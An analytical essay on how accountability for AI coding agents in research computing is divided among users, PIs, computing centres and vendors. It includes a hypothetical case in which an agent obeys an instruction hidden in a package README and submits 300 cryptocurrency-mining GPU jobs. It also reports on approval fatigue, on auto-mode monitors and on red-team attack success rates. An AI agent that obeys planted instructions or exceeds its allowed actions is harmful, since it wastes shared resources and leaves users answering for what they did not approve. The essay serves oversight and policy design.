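Kernel maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they now prefer to read it in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, according to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). As of June, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asked for details that help a reviewer much more than one word in a tag: which tools the contributor used, what prompts they gave, which parts were affected and how they tested the result.

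LPAR, a critical personal blog, objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether AI-generated code caused a defect. It also warns that the kernel's licence could become unenforceable in the United States, where the Copyright Office expects applicants to identify AI-generated parts of a work. The first objection is reasonable, although kernel developers keep public archives of their mailing lists, so the cover letters should survive. The second overestimates the old "Assisted-by: LLM" line, which never showed which parts of a change a model had written.

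A research project should therefore decide why it wants disclosure. LLVM wants labels only to help reviewers and explicitly does not use them to track generated code. NumPy asks for enough detail for both purposes. It also requires contributors to disclose *whether* they used AI and rejects pull requests that don't say. Read literally, this means that contributors who used no AI must say so too. A required question in the pull request form would collect this information and show every contributor the rule.

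### Dealing with unattended submissions

When a contribution seems to break LLVM's policy, maintainers can paste a standard reply asking the contributor to explain why the change deserves a review. They can also label the contribution "extractive", so that colleagues spend their time elsewhere. If the contributor does not improve it enough, moderators lock the discussion. Similarly, under Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools*, maintainers may close unproductive requests, whether or not AI was involved, and may block people who keep sending them.

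A standard reply asking for justification saves time when the contributor is a person, but an unattended agent may just respond with another long message to read. A project would do better to close the agent's pull request first and let a person ask to reopen it. Blocking an agent is less effective than blocking a person with a reputation to lose, because the operator can give the agent a new account.

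A research group could put these rules in its contribution guide: "A person must read every change before submitting it, and be able to explain it and answer reviewers' questions. Tell us whether you used AI tools, which ones, and for which parts. We close requests that an agent submitted without a person's approval, but anyone willing to take responsibility for the change may ask us to reopen the request. Maintainers may approve a bot in advance for a specific task."

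Universities can also help, because they know who their users are. A rule about university accounts would not have covered the agent MJ Rathbun, whose operator had given it its own accounts. An acceptable-use policy could close that gap by adding: "If you run an agent on our systems, you must approve anything it submits to an outside project or publishes about a person, whichever account it uses."

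## Whether the user alone can answer for an agent

A rule that users must approve whatever their agents send or publish works only if users have time to check it. Most computing centres hold the user alone accountable for what an agent does. This policy has a similar weakness, because it is hard to justify punishing people for actions they had no realistic chance to stop. How serious this weakness is depends on what "responsible" means.

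### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a doctoral student asks an agent to install a package for analysing microscope images. Someone has hidden an instruction in the package's README file, and the agent obeys it, submitting 300 GPU jobs that mine cryptocurrency for a stranger. The student notices ten hours later, after the jobs have used 600 GPU-hours. Her centre's policy makes her responsible for everything the agent does.

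This could mean that she must explain what happened, for example by giving staff the transcript and her settings. It could mean that she deserves blame, so the centre may suspend her account. It could also mean that she bears the cost of the 600 GPU-hours, or that she had a duty to prevent the jobs from running.

A person can be responsible in one of these ways and not in the others. If a car's brakes fail without warning, the driver has to tell the police what happened, and the driver's insurer may have to pay, but few people would blame the driver. The garage that serviced the car a week earlier may have had the duty to prevent the failure.

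Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a strict version of the duty to explain, which they call strict moral answerability. They argue that whoever puts an agent to work must answer for it regardless of fault, because that person had a chance to take precautions. On this view, the student owes her centre an explanation even if she was not careless. This is reasonable, since she knows what she asked for and holds the transcript, but it does not follow that she should lose her account or pay the bill.

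### Reasons to hold only the user responsible

There is a good case for holding only the user accountable. The user chose the agent, the task and the permissions, and benefits if the work succeeds. Often nobody else at the university knows that the agent is running, so a rule holding staff or the PI responsible would make them answer for something they cannot see.

The rule also requires no new procedures. Staff don't have to detect agents or decide whether a program counts as one, because the account holder is responsible for typed commands, scripts and agents alike. Users can't excuse a violation by saying that an agent did it. If they could, they would have an incentive to supervise their agents less.

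Evidence on who makes the decisions supports only part of this case. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a language model to identify the decisions in each. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and when the work was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Many of the accidents that worry computing centres, such as a wrong path in a deletion command, happen in execution, where the user has chosen to delegate most decisions to the agent.

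Lentner argues that agents increase the pace of errors but not their size, which would be a reason to leave the existing rule alone. He is right that an agent cannot delete more than its user could, but a faster pace gives one person more mistakes to answer for. Suppose people and agents both make one serious mistake in every 2,000 commands. At the median rates on the Harvard cluster, a person working eight hours a day would make one about every five weeks, while an agent would make one almost every day. The user would then answer for about 20 times as many mistakes.

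NERSC warns that an unrestricted agent can cause accidental damage much faster than a person can intervene. That speed matters most for the user's duty to prevent harm, because a user who is too slow to stop an agent can still explain afterwards what happened.

### How long it would take to check every command

An agent working at the Harvard median rate issues about 1,690 commands in eight hours. A user who spent ten seconds reviewing each one would need 4.7 hours. With two agents, the review would take 9.4 hours, which is longer than the working day.

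This estimate is rough because Zheng and colleagues counted processes, and one approval can cover many of them. A command that passes a file through three small programs can appear as three processes, and a script may start dozens. Harnesses also run many read-only commands without requiring approval, and the agent may not keep up the median rate all day. On the other hand, the monitor missed some very short commands, and Claude Code can edit files with a built-in tool that starts no new process but may still need approval.

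| Commands covered by one approval | Approvals in eight hours | Review at 10 seconds each | Review at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,690 | 4.7 hours | 14.1 hours |
| 5 | 339 | 56 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 85 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |

The bottom row is less manageable than it looks, because an approval that covers 20 commands usually covers a script. A user can read `ls results` in ten seconds but would need far longer for 200 lines of Python. The user would also be interrupted about every six minutes, which makes it hard to do anything else.

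Baum and colleagues make the same point with an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approved every reply, she would be doing much of the work she wanted to delegate. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that users and companies save money by supervising less, which gives them an incentive to move towards full autonomy whatever the rules require.

### What people do when an agent asks for approval

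Even users who have time to check an agent's actions may not check them carefully. The best figures on approval fatigue come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

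At these rates, a user would catch about 7% of dangerous commands over the 339 approvals in the middle row of the table, if such commands were equally likely at any point in the day. A centre that relies on approval prompts would then let the rest run.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a researcher with years of results stored nearby. Anthropic also used the experiment to justify a change to its product. But ordinary users' settings suggest that they are tired of permission prompts too. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance.

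Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans over taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people do read a request when they understand and care about its subject.

Baum and colleagues recommend doing most of the oversight before the agent starts work. The user would set rules and limits, such as a computing budget for an overnight run, and specify when the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, the user would inspect the records and revise the rules. Users can reasonably answer for limits they chose in advance, much more so than for their response to the 300th prompt of the day.

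Anthropic's solution is auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's commands. It has been the default on several of the company's plans since August. In the experiment, the second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. This probably makes accidents less likely, but it weakens the argument that the user approved the command. A researcher who never changed the default has left that decision to the vendor's software, but under most centres' rules she is still responsible for any dangerous commands it misses.

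### How long agents now work alone

Claims that agents can handle tasks of many hours are easy to misread. The best-known estimates come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would need for it, not how long an agent works alone. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

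According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds before the program finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Users therefore supervise much of this work closely, but a small part of it hardly at all.

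People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Newer users let it approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, which may well be better than clicking through prompts but requires them to be at the keyboard.

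Supervision was also least common in the most complex tasks. Among the tasks that Anthropic's business customers gave its models, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of the actions in the simplest but only 67% in the most complex.

These figures are from early 2026 or before, and products have changed since. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act. Nobody can supervise such an agent by watching it. The user can only choose its permissions and limits well and check its records regularly, so a policy that requires "active monitoring" either bans always-on agents or sets a requirement that users won't meet.

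### When the user did nothing unusual

The student whose agent mined cryptocurrency had only installed a package, which contained a hidden instruction. A person installing the same package without an agent would probably never see the instruction, or would ignore it. On the Harvard cluster, 58.1% of the people who ran agents used them to copy code from a hosting site or install packages.

Zheng and colleagues point out that add-ons (skills, plugins, MCP servers and hooks) also bring in other people's code or instructions, which then run under the user's identity with access to the group's folders and allocation. At Harvard, 16.3% of agent users ran such add-ons.

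How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the product. A company called Trajectory Labs tested 72 attack scenarios ten times each against several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 succeeded in Codex's automatic review mode and 137 in its unrestricted mode. Anthropic commissioned the test, OpenAI has since updated its review mode, and zero successes in 720 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of a few in a thousand. But the simulated user was equally careful in every case, so the differences came from the vendors' choices and, within Codex, from the mode setting.

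The four meanings of responsibility lead to different answers for the student. She can explain what happened as well as anyone. The project will probably bear the loss. Blaming her would be fair only if she had ignored a warning or switched off a protection. Her duty to prevent the attack depends on what she could have done. If the centre offered a sandbox that blocked job submission, she could have used it, but if it offered nothing, her only real options were to read every file in the package or not to use an agent.

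Wharton holds users accountable even though it doubts that they can choose the right controls. It wants users to learn in training both that they are accountable and that they may not be able to choose the right controls. Wharton warns in its guidelines that uninformed users may make "a series of reasonable decisions" and still expose university data.

These positions are compatible if accountability means giving an explanation and the institution is mostly responsible for prevention. Wharton comes close to this by requiring the systems that hold data to protect it. It would be unfair for the school to tell users they cannot judge the risk and then discipline them for judging it wrongly.

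### Blame and the moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this kind of unfairness after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the plant's managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks. The operators made the wrong decision partly because their instruments gave them the wrong information.

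Another case is closer to supervising an agent. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's original automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Public attention soon moved to the safety driver, who faced possible criminal charges when Elish was writing. Elish cites research showing that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine that normally works without them.

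The comparison with researchers has limits. The safety driver's job was to monitor, while a researcher chooses to run an agent and benefits from it. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, and few people outside a university hear about a deleted folder. She also writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines cannot be.

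Her argument still applies to the way companies describe their tools. She quotes Elon Musk telling Tesla drivers in 2015 that they could almost take their hands off the wheel, but that this did not mean "abdicating responsibility". Anthropic similarly writes that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours, and in the same article recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A folder that 30 researchers share probably deserves the same care, so a user who leaves an agent running there without reviewing its changes could end up in the position Elish describes.

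She also discusses accidents in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not tell this from the machine, and investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the accidents. A centre can learn from this by collecting the transcript and system logs before it writes to the user about a breach.

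*Don't blame me* (2026) reports a related experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated drone through ten critical situations. The researchers varied whether a support system restricted the actions participants could choose, but this did not change how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI or its developer. The researchers conclude that oversight meant to prevent ethically bad outcomes must be designed to give overseers the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. An approval prompt that shows only a script's name gives the user very little knowledge or control.

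### What California's law prevents a user from arguing

California has turned part of the centres' rule into law. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, passed as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts, which gives the effective date as 1 January 2026, calls the prohibition narrow.

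The section leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence (analysis for the California Legislature, 2025).

Suppose the student's agent had also deleted a labmate's data, and the labmate sued her in California. She could not defend herself by saying the agent acted on its own, and neither could the vendor if the labmate sued it. She could still argue that nobody would have expected an image-analysis package to contain such an attack, or that the vendor or the university was partly at fault.

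AB 316 therefore supports the rule that "the agent did it" is no excuse, but not the rule that the user alone is responsible, because it still lets people blame each other. It also creates no new right to compensation, so the labmate would still have to show negligence or some other ground. It applies to lawsuits, not to a university's own discipline, although a university that uses AI can itself be a defendant.

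*The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that negligence law may cover only some harms because people cannot always foresee what a complex agent will do. If neither the student nor anyone else could have expected the deletion, the labmate might get no compensation.

Strict liability would close the gap by making somebody pay regardless of fault. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes it for the people who configure an agent's operating parameters, so that firms cannot avoid liability by blaming the agent's autonomy. This would help injured people, but it does not single out the user, because several parties can configure an agent on a cluster. The student writes the request, the vendor sets the default mode, and the centre may install its own settings.

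### Giving the centre, the PI or the vendor a share

A computing centre is well placed to prevent harm because it controls the file system and the scheduler. In the student's case, a limit of 20 GPUs per account would have kept the loss to 200 GPU-hours over the ten hours. She could not have set that limit in the scheduler herself.

The main objection to holding the centre responsible as well is cost. A centre with three staff cannot promise to stop every accident, and it cannot see what happens on a user's laptop. If it had to pay for agents' mistakes, it might ban agents. Users might also take less care if they expected the centre to protect them.

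A duty limited to what the centre controls avoids most of this. It could cover published limits, recoverable copies of important folders and accurate advice. The centre could also protect users who follow that advice: "If you used a set-up the centre recommends and stayed within its limits, we will not treat an agent's accident as misconduct. You must still report it and help us find out what happened." The recommended set-ups need dates, because such advice can quickly become outdated, as Purdue found with the settings it withdrew.

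Principal investigators can limit how a project uses its allocation, but they can also create pressure to cut corners. A PI who expects new results every morning has in effect told the group to run agents overnight, so disciplining only the student who ran them would be wrong. Wharton similarly argues that managers must give staff room to review an agent's work and require them to do so.

But a PI cannot supervise the agents themselves. If 12 group members each run one agent for a day, the agents issue more than 20,000 commands. PIs should therefore be responsible only for decisions they actually make, such as how much computing time an unattended agent may use and which data it may read. Broader responsibility would probably lead cautious PIs to forbid agents altogether.

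Vendors can prevent some harms for all their users. They train the model, write the harness and choose its default settings, and they have far more evidence about failures than any university. Anthropic, for example, could see that people approve almost everything an agent asks to do. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems could track which text came from outside, so that a README could never authorise an action such as changing permissions. Vendors are much better placed than individual students to build this into a harness.

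Vendors can reply that they don't know what is in a researcher's folders and didn't give the agent access to them. Their contracts usually exclude most liability, and a university has little power to change those terms. If a student runs an open-source harness with a model on the cluster's own GPUs, there may be no company to hold responsible.

Universities can still benefit from buying accounts centrally. Anthropic promised to notify enterprise administrators before auto mode became the default for their accounts, and those administrators can lock the mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. Researchers with personal subscriptions get no such help from the university. An institution that buys the accounts also makes a choice that individual users would otherwise make, so it should answer for the defaults it picks.

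### Dividing responsibility according to control

A more general approach is to ask what each person or organisation could have changed. For the cryptocurrency jobs, the answers might look like this:

| Who | What they controlled | What they could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Student | The task, the package and the agent's permissions | An explanation, and any protection she switched off |
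| PI | The project's allocation | Failing to set a limit for unattended work |
| Centre | Limits on jobs and GPUs | Letting one account use 60 GPUs without a check |
| Vendor | The model, the harness and the default mode | Weak resistance to hidden instructions |
| Attacker | The hidden instruction | The theft |

Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and argue that responsibility lies in a different place for each. On a cluster, a specification failure might occur when a user never sets a spending limit, and a translation failure might occur when the user sets one but the harness applies it wrongly. A compliance failure occurs when the agent ignores a correctly applied rule, and an inspection failure occurs when nobody reads the log.

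This is fairer than user-only accountability, but it takes much more work because someone has to reconstruct the incident from records that the user, the centre and the vendor hold separately. Each has a reason to blame the others. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that no one seems responsible for its failure. A badly run inquiry into shared control could also end with no one held responsible.

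A centre can limit the work by having the user explain every incident and having staff examine how much control other people had over the agent only if the loss is serious or the centre is considering a punishment. Most incidents are wasted jobs that don't require this further investigation. Spending a few days on it seems reasonable when an account could be suspended or a dataset has been destroyed.

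### Treating the agent as a separate party

Separate identities for agents would help with two of the four meanings. They would make an explanation easier to check and would prevent some harm by letting staff limit what an agent can do.

Holding the agent itself responsible would not help with blame or cost. An agent owns nothing, so it cannot repay 600 GPU-hours. Suspending its account may be a useful precaution, but it is meaningless as a punishment because the operator can start another agent.

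*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* objects even to describing agents as entities that decide or understand. It argues that such language creates a moral crumple zone, where accountability disappears because it is assigned to a subject that does not exist. Elish used that term for nearly the opposite problem, in which a real person receives too much blame. Both problems can occur under one policy. A centre might accept "the agent misunderstood" as an excuse from a senior professor but suspend a student for the same accident.

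The objection calls for careful wording, but it does not count against separate accounts. A scheduled backup can have its own account without anyone thinking it bears responsibility. The same work also warns against relying on an agent's explanation of its own behaviour, which it describes as a story made up afterwards, and calls for records that the infrastructure captures at the time. A separate account would make those records easier to keep. If the student's agent had had its own account, staff could have found all 300 jobs in a minute and cancelled them without locking her out, and the bill would still have gone to her project.
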